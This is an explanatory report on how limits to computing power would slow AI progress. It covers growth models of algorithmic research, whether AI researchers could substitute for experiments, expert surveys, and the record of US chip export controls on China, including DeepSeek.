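In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published method of building and training a model and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained combinations of these with up to 10^19 FLOP and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale, newer text collections increased efficiency 12-fold and newer methods increased it 3.7-fold. Improving both increased efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well below the 44-fold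 gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

The oldest model in their test, GPT-2, is already a Transformer, so a gain of only 3.7-fold from later changes to the model fits the MIT finding that most innovations after the Transformer add little at small scale. Patel and Han argue that this undervalues the later work, much of which made very large runs possible by keeping them from failing or running out of memory.

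Gains from better data may instead shrink with scale. A small model can hold only a limited amount of information, so it benefits greatly from carefully selected text. A large model can learn from more text, even of lower quality, and discarding too much may hurt it. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering data shrank as compute grew, until using all the text worked best. If that pattern is general, better data would most help developers under a strict compute cap, offsetting part of what they lost from scale-dependent algorithms.

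Nobody has measured in a comparable way how the gains from post-training change with compute. Forethought expects the gains to grow as compute increases. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for correct answers, so a model that almost never succeeds gives them almost nothing to reward. Small models also seem to stop improving earlier. Data selection and pre-training come before post-training and affect its results, which makes a controlled experiment difficult.

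### What a compute cap would leave

A compute cap can limit an innovation's benefits without preventing its discovery. Barnett's catalogue shows that the team behind the Transformer used little compute by today's standards, and the design's advantage over the LSTM is visible even in tiny models. A cap at the level the team used would have allowed researchers to discover the Transformer but prevented most of its eventual benefits.

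Other innovations, such as multi-query attention and sparse attention, would be harder to recognise because they waste compute in small models. *On the Origin* warns that limits on compute could hinder the discovery of such innovations, as well as prevent developers from using what they already know.

Researchers disagree about how large the experiments need to be. In a guest article for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson, a co-author of the Chicago study, responds to an objection from Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few teams can afford frontier training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many gains that depend on scale. A cap on the largest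 runs would allow such experiments, but a strict limit on total computing might prevent them.

If a government froze training at today's frontier, developers would keep the advantage that the Transformer has at that scale and lose only the further advantage that larger runs would have brought. They could also test new ideas with far more compute than either team used. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a freeze would stop part of the measured progress than that it would make new discoveries rare.

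For the same reason, Forethought argues that a cap on training runs would stay effective for longer than the usual threefold rate of algorithmic progress implies, which weakens the case for also restricting research. Restricting algorithms while letting compute grow would work less well than expected, because larger runs make a scale-dependent innovation more valuable and easier to notice. Even a poor version of it might clearly beat the older method. Forethought adds that unknown algorithms may become useful only at scales nobody has reached, so the past is an uncertain guide to the effects of either policy.

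Scale-dependent innovations could also add to overhang. Suppose that during a compute cap, researchers discover a method that saves half the compute at the permitted scale but would save 95 percent in a run a thousand times larger. The method does little to weaken the cap while the cap lasts. If the government later lifts the cap, the first run at the larger scale gains the 20-fold saving as well as the extra compute.

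Sanderson and colleagues and *On the Origin* reach different policy conclusions from compatible results because they address different questions. Sanderson and colleagues ask whether hardware controls can prevent further progress. In their nanoGPT tests, which start with a Transformer, other innovations still help small models, so they conclude that such controls are not enough and that governments also need ways to understand and perhaps guide algorithmic research. *On the Origin* starts with the LSTM and examines where most past progress came from. It attributes most of that progress to innovations that became more valuable as compute grew, and concludes that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

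Josephson's later article brings the two positions closer together. He guesses that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 percent of the total historical gain, and expects hardware controls to slow progress without stopping it. A government could therefore cite both studies in favour of a compute cap as a way to gain time, but according to both, a cap alone would not prevent all further improvement.

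## Growth models of a compute restriction, and the expert estimates behind them

Forecasters use growth models to estimate how quickly researchers would find new innovations with less compute, which experiments on known innovations cannot show. These models apply a formula from the economics of research to AI. They can estimate how many years of delay a policy would cause, but the result depends heavily on a few inputs. Some inputs come from company records, and others are AI researchers' best guesses.

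### How compute turns into better algorithms

The formula goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, who later co-wrote the study of the research effort behind Moore's law. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a version in which experiment compute produces algorithmic progress:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency A improves, and E is experiment compute. The exponent λ measures how strongly research responds to compute. If λ is 0.5, researchers need four times as much experiment compute to improve algorithms twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

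growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless developers add enough compute to compensate. If β is 0.3, each doubling lowers the growth rate by only 19 percent.

Suppose algorithms have been improving threefold a year when a government freezes experiment compute at its current level. E is then constant, and the formula has an exact solution:

A(t) = (1 + β × ln 3 × t)^(1/β)

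where t is the number of years since the freeze and A starts at 1. The table compares two values of β with the old trend.

| Years after the freeze | Trend without a freeze | Freeze, β = 0.3 | Freeze, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x | 2.6x | 2.1x |
| 3 | 27x | 9.9x | 4.3x |
| 5 | 243x | 26x | 6.5x |
| 10 | 59,000x | 129x | 12x |

The freeze has little effect in the first year, and an observer might not notice it because measurements of algorithmic progress differ so widely. By the fifth year, algorithms improve about 1.6-fold a year if β is 0.3 and 1.2-fold if β is 1. Progress never stops completely, because the formula puts no upper limit on algorithmic efficiency.

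The exponent λ does not appear in the solution because it matters only when compute changes. If the government instead cut experiment compute to a tenth and λ were 0.5, algorithms would at first improve about a third as fast as before (on a logarithmic scale). After five years, they would be about 4 times as efficient as at the start if β were 0.3, or 2.7 times if β were 1.

Unfortunately, the historical record says little about which column of the table is right. As long as experiment compute grows exponentially, the formula settles into a steady state in which

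growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Researchers can therefore estimate the ratio of λ to β from past data, but progress during a freeze depends on β alone. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of about 0.95 for the ratio at OpenAI. A λ of 1 with a β of 1.05 and a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.32 both give roughly that ratio. Both pairs fit steady past growth equally well, but the first implies a sixfold improvement over a five-year freeze and the second implies a 24-fold improvement. Nagy and colleagues had the same difficulty separating Moore's law from Wright's law.

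### Slower growth in compute

Whitfill and colleagues use the formula to forecast the time horizon of AI systems. This measure of capability comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and employs Becker. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the compute that companies used for research and training also grew exponentially.

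In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute. With the paper's estimates, the steady state is

growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + 0.95 × growth of experiment compute)

All growth rates here are logarithmic. The factor 0.454 means that ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. If training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that rate. Halving the growth rate of compute, for example from fourfold to twofold a year, would lengthen the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to 14.

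Whitfill and colleagues apply this rule to an ordinary business forecast instead of a government restriction. They reconstruct OpenAI's spending on research and training compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and data from Epoch AI. They then add OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. In these projections, compute keeps growing at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assume that growth stays at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030 and that chips keep getting cheaper at the past rate.

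On this path, AI systems would reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. They would reach 80 percent seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them falls in the years of slow growth. A restriction that took effect soon would likewise delay distant capabilities much more than capabilities that developers are close to reaching.

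#### Restricting training or experiments

The same equation suggests that if training compute and experiment compute had been growing at the same rate, freezing training compute while experiment compute kept growing would remove about half the growth in time horizons. Freezing only experiment compute would eventually remove nearly as much, but this would take several years because algorithmic progress slows gradually.

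A developer under a training cap could move its unused training compute into experiments, but this would not help much. One calculation by Whitfill and colleagues assumes that final training runs take only a tenth of OpenAI's research and training compute. Moving that tenth into experiments would increase experiment compute by about 11 percent. The estimate for a training cap also assumes that experiments remain as useful when nobody can train a larger model. That would be wrong if the benefits of many remaining innovations appear only at large scale.

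#### The test on Llama and Qwen

Under the proportional rule, a given increase in compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of models that differ in size within each family but use nearly the same methods. They inferred most models' time horizons from benchmark scores. They measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

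The 30 data points come from several combinations of model family and benchmark, and cover about four orders of magnitude in training compute. When each combination was allowed its own starting level, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation in time horizons. This rose to 95 percent after a correction for the Llama models, because Meta had trained small and large ones on the same amount of text, which is not the most efficient use of compute.

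The gains seemed to level off slightly in the largest models. If that is real, each further gain will take more compute than the last, and a slowdown will cause longer delays. In a version of the model with diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

The test supports the link between training compute and time horizons. It provides no evidence for the other half of the model, in which algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, because the methods in each family stayed the same. That half matters most for whether a compute restriction would also slow algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues call their evidence limited and point out that other models would pass the same test.

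It has also become less certain that past growth was steady. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from a group of forecasters at the AI Futures Project, notes that time horizons had recently been doubling about every four months. One possible explanation it discusses is that companies began to expand reinforcement learning very quickly in 2024, and that this growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute. If so, the rate of progress depended on how developers divided their compute as well as on the total, and a forecast based on the total alone could miss changes in that rate.

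#### Adding human researchers

The main model treats experiment compute as the only input to research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, using an estimate that labour accounts for about two-thirds of the input to algorithmic research at OpenAI and compute for one-third. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If hiring continued at that pace, halving compute growth would reduce the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent.

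The difference is small because training compute affects the time horizon directly, whatever the researchers do. By the same arithmetic, stopping the growth of compute while companies kept hiring would eventually slow the growth in time horizons by about 90 percent, so that time horizons doubled about every five years.

The equation holds only eventually, once AI research reaches a steady state. Whitfill and colleagues expect research to approach a new steady state within months while compute grows quickly, but it would take much longer after a complete freeze. The earlier table shows that algorithms could still become 6 to 26 times as efficient over the first five years. For a temporary restriction, those years may matter more than the steady state.

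### A tenfold cut in research compute

A government could also go beyond a freeze and take away compute that developers already use. A 2026 analysis using a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model estimates that cutting a company's research compute to a tenth would slow its AI progress by a factor of about 6, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. Research compute here includes experiments, final training runs and running AI agents that do research, and the analysis assumes that the company cuts all three by the same proportion.

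The sixfold slowdown is relative to a freeze in compute at its current level, with the number of human researchers fixed in both cases. An advance that would take two years with compute frozen would take about 12 years after the cut. The slowdown would be larger relative to a world in which compute kept growing.

#### Why a cut differs from a smaller total

Most growth models multiply algorithmic efficiency by all the training compute a developer has ever used. This works poorly for a sudden cut in compute. Dividing the accumulated total by ten would imply that the developer's best AI model suddenly got worse, although the developer would still have it. If the total were left unchanged, every new algorithm would also improve training runs that finished years ago, so the cut would seem to do little harm.

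The 2026 analysis avoids both problems by applying each algorithm only to training that takes place after its discovery. Let K be the effective compute that has gone into the company's models so far and T the computing power it uses for training. Then

rate of progress = T × A / K

When T falls to a tenth, the rate of progress also falls to a tenth. The rate then partly recovers until K and A grow at the same rate, because algorithms keep improving while K grows slowly.

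#### Where the sixfold figure comes from

The eventual slowdown, N, follows from comparing the company after the cut with the same company under a freeze, each at the point where it reaches capability K. The rate of progress is N times lower after the cut, so T × A must also be N times lower. Since T is ten times lower, A must be 10/N times higher. A is higher because the company has less computing power and so needs better algorithms to reach K.

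According to the idea-production formula, two things then slow its algorithmic research. It has a tenth of the experiment compute, which reduces the growth rate by a factor of 10^λ. Its algorithms are also already better, and so harder to improve, which reduces the growth rate by a further factor of (10/N)^β. Together these must equal the total slowdown:

N = 10^λ × (10/N)^β

and therefore

N = 10^((λ + β)/(1 + β))

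If β is very large, meaning that ideas get harder to find extremely quickly, N approaches 10 and progress slows in proportion to the cut. If β is near zero, meaning that ideas hardly get harder to find, N approaches 10^λ, which is the direct effect on research alone. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, N is 10^0.75, or about 5.6, close to the published median. With the same λ and β at 0.3, N is about 4.1.

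The formula also works for cuts of other sizes if 10 is replaced by the factor by which compute falls. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, halving research compute would slow progress 1.7-fold. Estimates for very large cuts are less certain because λ might change. A company with a hundredth of its old compute might be unable to run some experiments.

The simulations gave similar results at different stages of AI development. With typical values for the other inputs, the slowdown ranged from 5.2-fold to about sixfold, depending on how capable AI was when the compute cut came. If the cut came two years before AI could take over all of a company's programming, the median slowdown was about fivefold. Most of the uncertainty came from the current rate of algorithmic progress.

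The model may also underestimate the slowdown because it treats AI development as one continuous training run, in which a developer never has to start from scratch. But a new design may require a fresh training run, which would take ten times as long on a tenth of the hardware.

### Whether AI researchers could replace experiments

Both slowdown estimates assume that experiments limit research. The opposing argument is that enormous numbers of AI systems could do researchers' work and find better algorithms without additional hardware. These would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would improve the algorithms further. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules this out by assumption.

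Whether such a feedback loop could work depends on how well research labour can substitute for experiment compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When it is below 1, both inputs are necessary, and adding only one soon stops helping. The table shows the effect of giving a company a thousand times more research labour but the same experiment compute, assuming that labour and compute start with equal weight.

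| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Increase in research effort from 1,000 times more labour |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08x |
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 1 | 32x |
| 2 | 266x |

If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort, so a freeze on compute would hold back AI researchers almost as much as human ones. If σ is 2, a freeze would hardly constrain AI researchers.

#### Two estimates from the same companies

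In 2025, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways, using data on the staff and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The first used total research compute and gave a σ of about 2.6, which would mean labour could easily replace compute. The second allowed for the growing size of frontier models by measuring compute as the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. That gave a σ of about zero, which would mean labour could hardly replace compute.

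The two results lead to opposite conclusions about a compute freeze because they differ on how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, the growth in research compute since 2014 has let each of them run many more experiments. If useful experiments must grow along with frontier models, much of that extra compute has only kept the number of experiments from falling. Data from four companies over a decade are too limited to show which is right, particularly since staff and compute grew together.

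If a freeze stopped the largest permitted training run from growing, researchers would not need increasingly large experiments, because experiments of a fixed size would stay equally close to the frontier. Research could therefore continue during a freeze even under the second estimate, though that estimate implies that more AI labour would do little to speed it up.

#### When progress would accelerate

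Davidson, who argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, makes the most detailed case for acceleration. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, he and a co-author consider what would happen once AI systems can do all AI research. They use r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, even on fixed hardware, and more time if r is below 1.

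They estimate that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and put the probability of acceleration at about 60 percent. They also estimate that software could become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching its limits. That would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent growth rate of effective compute, about tenfold a year. But they say the upper part of this range involves a good deal of guesswork.

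The numbers that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI are less favourable to acceleration. If AI labour could fully replace experiment compute, r would be about λ/β, or 0.95, just below the threshold. If labour supplied two-thirds of the research input and compute the rest, with σ at 1, the equivalent figure would be 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.64. Progress on fixed hardware would then slow. One reason for the difference is that Forethought adjusts its estimate upwards to account for AI researchers becoming more capable as well as more numerous.

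This distinction between ability and number is central to the AI Futures Project's model. In its simulations, faster programming helps less and less because the company runs out of compute for testing what its programmers build. Fast acceleration usually requires improvements in what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Someone with better taste can get more from the same number of experiments.

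In 38 percent of the simulations, better research taste was enough to make each doubling of research speed faster than the last, even without more compute or better programming. In the median simulation, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the one before. These percentages reflect the forecasters' own uncertainty. The forecasters say that only some of the model's inputs are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

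AI researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* expected the time needed for experiments to limit progress even if AI supplied abundant labour. But they thought AI could get considerably more from the same compute by removing subtle bugs, stopping unpromising runs early and choosing projects better. It could also concentrate on research that needs few large experiments, such as the software that lets a model use tools. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold, and they stressed their uncertainty.

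People who doubt that experiments impose a strict limit also point to salaries. If more or better researchers would add almost nothing at today's level of compute, companies could switch to fewer and weaker researchers and lose almost nothing, yet AI companies pay very high salaries to avoid doing so. Skill therefore matters at current staffing levels, but the benefit of extra skill could still run out long before a company had a thousand times as much of it.

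#### What substitution means for a restriction

AI labour makes the timing of a restriction more important. If a government froze compute before AI systems could do most AI research, the freeze would also delay those systems. If it froze compute after that point, the idea-production formula with compute as its only input would probably understate how much progress continued.

The type of restriction would also matter more. AI researchers run on the same chips as experiments and training runs, so a limit on a company's total compute would restrict all three, while a limit on training runs would still let the company use its chips for AI researchers. The tenfold cut described above reduces AI labour as well as experiments. It still slows progress about sixfold in the median simulation, because by that stage the AI Futures Project's model depends far more on experiments than on labour.

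### What AI researchers say about the inputs

In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts asked researchers how much less AI capabilities would have improved over the past decade if a given input to progress had grown less. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17 percent) replied. Each respondent answered a random selection of the survey's questions.

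| Imagined change over the past decade | Median estimate of lost progress |
|---|---|
| Half as much research effort | 25% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much work on training data | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |

The medians add up to 220 percent, so they cannot be shares of the credit for progress. They suggest that respondents thought cheap hardware mattered more than the number of researchers, which is consistent with experiments limiting research. But the questions describe very different kinds of change, because the hardware question halves the growth of an input, while the question about research effort halves the level of effort and leaves its growth rate unchanged.

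Those two changes have very different effects in the idea-production formula. Halving research input at every date would make algorithms permanently worse by a fixed factor, but they would soon improve at the old rate again. If λ/β is 0.95 and algorithms improve threefold a year, the loss would be about seven months' progress, or 6 percent of a decade's. The respondents' median estimate was four times that.

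The median answer for hardware, 60 percent, is also surprisingly high. Cheaper and better-used chips accounted for between 20 and 45 percent of past growth in training compute. Halving that contribution would remove 10 to 20 percent of the growth in compute and, by the proportional rule, a similar share of AI progress. Respondents may have assumed, plausibly, that companies would never have raised their budgets so much if chips had stayed expensive. They may also have overlooked how much of the growth in compute came from spending. Respondents were not asked for their reasoning.

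A larger survey repeated the questions the next year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, though each question again went to only some of them. Falling hardware costs still ranked first. Research effort again ranked near the bottom, and so did progress in algorithms, which had tied for second in 2022.

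Grace and colleagues conclude that all the inputs contributed substantially. They argue that the fairly even answers count against the common view that cheap computing is the main cause of AI progress. But they also found suspiciously many answers of exactly 0 or 100 percent, which suggests that some respondents misunderstood the question. For instance, someone who thought it asked how much progress would remain would have given the opposite of the intended answer.

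In an older survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 51 percent of the participating experts said that unlimited computing resources would at least double the rate of progress in AI research. The rest expected less than a doubling or gave no such estimate. That result is hard to reconcile with the simple idea-production formula, in which unlimited experiment compute produces unlimited progress. It fits better with a low elasticity of substitution, where a shortage of researchers eventually limits progress just as a shortage of compute does. However, many of these experts answered before large language models had shown how much extra compute could achieve, and they might answer differently now.

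The AI Futures Project polled AI researchers for one of its model's most important inputs, the response of algorithmic progress to experiment compute, which corresponds to λ. The sixfold slowdown therefore depends partly on researchers' opinions. With β at 1, a λ of 0.3 gives a slowdown of about 4.5-fold and a λ of 0.7 gives about sevenfold. Researchers see every day which experiments have to wait for chips, so they know something useful about the effects of small changes in compute, but few of them have ever had to work with a tenth of the compute they had the year before.

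## What actual restrictions have done: export controls, building limits and training pauses

Chinese AI developers have had fewer advanced chips than they wanted since October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales to China. They are the closest example of an industry working under a long-lasting limit on compute. Three shorter restrictions followed in 2026, when Texas held up new data centres and OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training.

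None of these cases resembles a worldwide cap. Chinese developers could still read foreign research, rent chips abroad and learn from stronger American models. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks or months, and rival companies carried on.

### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. Its first rule covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing only the connections. Its H800, designed for China, did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The A800 was a similar version of an older chip.

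A year later, BIS dropped the test for connection speed and limited processing power instead, which ended sales of both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had only about 15 percent of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic but faster memory. This made it poor for training but fairly good for running finished models.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts the fastest AI chips; Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 |
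| October 2023 | The US bars the A800 and H800; Nvidia designs the H20 |
| December 2024 | The US restricts HBM; China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| April 2025 | The US requires licences for the H20, which stops sales |
| July 2025 | The US agrees to license the H20 again |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to sales of the much faster H200 |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to review H200 applications case by case |
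| August 2026 | China lets in some H200s, also case by case |
| November 2026 | The US extends its controls to rented computing; Nvidia stops shipping the H200 to China |

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions attached to the January 2026 rule. A manufacturer could ship to China no more than half of what it shipped to US customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the US had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25 percent tariff on them as they passed through the country.

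From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved just over 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Tencent received permission for all 150,000 chips it wanted, and Alibaba for 75,000 of roughly 950,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

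Beijing then limited H200 shipments more than Washington did. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in July. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000.

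Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2.2 percent of its data-centre revenue. If those sales covered 600,000 chips, the average price was $4,000, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. So either most of the chips in Hong Kong did not yet count as Nvidia sales, or the figure of 600,000 is too high. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped the shipments but did not give a reason.

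#### Rented chips

The first rules restricted where a chip could go but not who could use it remotely. For example, a Chinese company could rent Nvidia's best chips in a Malaysian data centre. BIS had advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will give a company with a Chinese parent access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already in place. Data centres that already serve such customers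 above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Separately, most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because the US government sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on.

The new rule could face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which suggests that officials disagreed about it.

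Neither side's policy looks settled. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett has said Washington will tighten the controls if it confirms that some of the best chips have reached China. US policy changed three times in 2025 alone, so the Chinese record shows the effects of shifting and leaky controls, and steady controls might have had different effects.

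### China's supply of compute

The controls have clearly reduced the number of top American chips in China, but their effect on the compute available to Chinese developers is harder to measure. Epoch AI's survey of large AI clusters found that 15 percent of their combined computing power was in China in March 2025 and 75 percent was in the United States. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners disclose less than American ones. It also counted chips by location, so chips that Chinese companies rented abroad were counted under other countries.

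The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from chips rented in overseas data centres and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Domestic chips and legal imports would supply the other 60 percent or so. If the November rule stopped both the rentals and the smuggling completely, Chinese companies would lose around 40 percent of the compute they would otherwise have had, but enforcement will probably be weaker than that.

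The H200 approvals were small compared with the world market. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so all the chips that BIS approved in six months would equal roughly half the TPU capacity that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the approved chips may never have reached a Chinese data centre. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that it was unclear how many approvals had led to shipments.

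#### Smuggling

Estimates of smuggling vary widely because neither sellers nor buyers report it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion. In a closed hearing on 1 December 2026, he acknowledged that some American AI chips had gone to China in breach of the rules, according to a Democratic lawmaker's account in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). He did not say that they were Nvidia's. According to the committee's own account, quoted in CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*, he refused to say whether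 he stood by his earlier statements. The hearing makes it harder to deny that smuggling happens, but it doesn't help estimate how much occurs.

#### Domestic chips

Chinese companies also buy AI chips from domestic designers, the largest of which is Huawei. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler was defending the controls, so he had a reason to favour a low figure, and output has probably grown since.

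SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, had capacity for about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month at the end of September 2026, up 10 percent in a year, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. That figure is a poor measure of its capacity to make AI chips, because it includes every kind of wafer and most of them use older processes. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines from ASML, and Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry analyst quoted in the article, says these machines remain a bottleneck.

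Memory may be an even tighter limit. The three companies that make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are outside China, and since December 2024 US rules have stopped them from selling it there as a separate component. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM beforehand, so their chip output since then may be higher than they can sustain once the stocks run out. Chinese memory makers would have to produce HBM to replace those stocks, and the US also restricts some of the equipment for making it.

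The H200 decision partly undermined the HBM rule. Each H200 contains 141 gigabytes of HBM, so every chip that enters China brings in memory that a Chinese chip designer could not have imported separately.

### DeepSeek's efficiency under the controls

DeepSeek is the best-known evidence that a shortage of chips need not stop algorithmic progress. According to its technical report, training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, or about eight weeks on the company's 2,048 chips. At the report's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that cost about $5.6 million. This figure excludes earlier research and test runs, so it is not the total DeepSeek spent to create the model.

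Several methods kept the cost of training low. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each word or piece of a word, which reduces the number of operations about 18-fold. DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

Those methods would save money for any developer. Others compensated for the loss of fast connections between chips under the 2022 rule. DeepSeek restricted each piece of text to parts of the model on at most four machines, so that less data had to travel. It arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit. It also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, about 15 percent, to handle communication. These measures took engineering time as well as processing units, although developers with H100s also have to manage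 traffic between chips.

The H800s used to train DeepSeek-V3 were legal to sell to China until October 2023. The model is therefore evidence about the first and weakest version of the controls, which did not limit how fast a chip could do arithmetic. It cannot show what DeepSeek would have achieved with H20s or with no American chips.

#### What DeepSeek says about chips

DeepSeek itself has not claimed that efficiency made up for the shortage. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's technical report for V3.2, released in December 2025, said that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because DeepSeek had trained it with less compute. The company planned to close that gap with more pre-training compute.

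A company has reasons to blame a chip shortage for its weaknesses, but DeepSeek's explanation fits the experiments on scale-dependent innovations. Better methods let DeepSeek get a lot from a few thousand chips, and the same methods would have helped more with more chips.

The amounts involved are not large by current standards. A company limited to about 750 H100s, as in the November 2026 rule, could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run, but it would need five months to supply as many chip-hours. A run ten times as large would take over four years.

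#### Borrowed methods and borrowed answers

DeepSeek took most of what it used from public research. The Transformer came from Google, and the technique of filling a gap in the middle of a text came from OpenAI. DeepSeek also adapted a method published by Meta researchers for training a model to predict several words at once. Barnett thinks export controls barely slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because most published innovations needed little compute. Copying an innovation takes even less compute than developing it.

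Chinese developers may also have learned directly from American models. In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. Outsiders cannot tell how much any distillation helped. CNBC, as cited by Global Times, reported that limits on distillation, together with tighter access to Nvidia chips, could widen the gap between leading Chinese and American models through 2027. If limits on distillation have that effect, part of China's apparent efficiency came from compute that American companies paid for.

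DeepSeek is thus a strong example of a lab catching up with limited compute. It is much weaker evidence about progress under a worldwide cap, because nobody would then publish results from larger runs or offer a stronger model to learn from.

### The gap in capability

Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models overall. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on tests of hacking skills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

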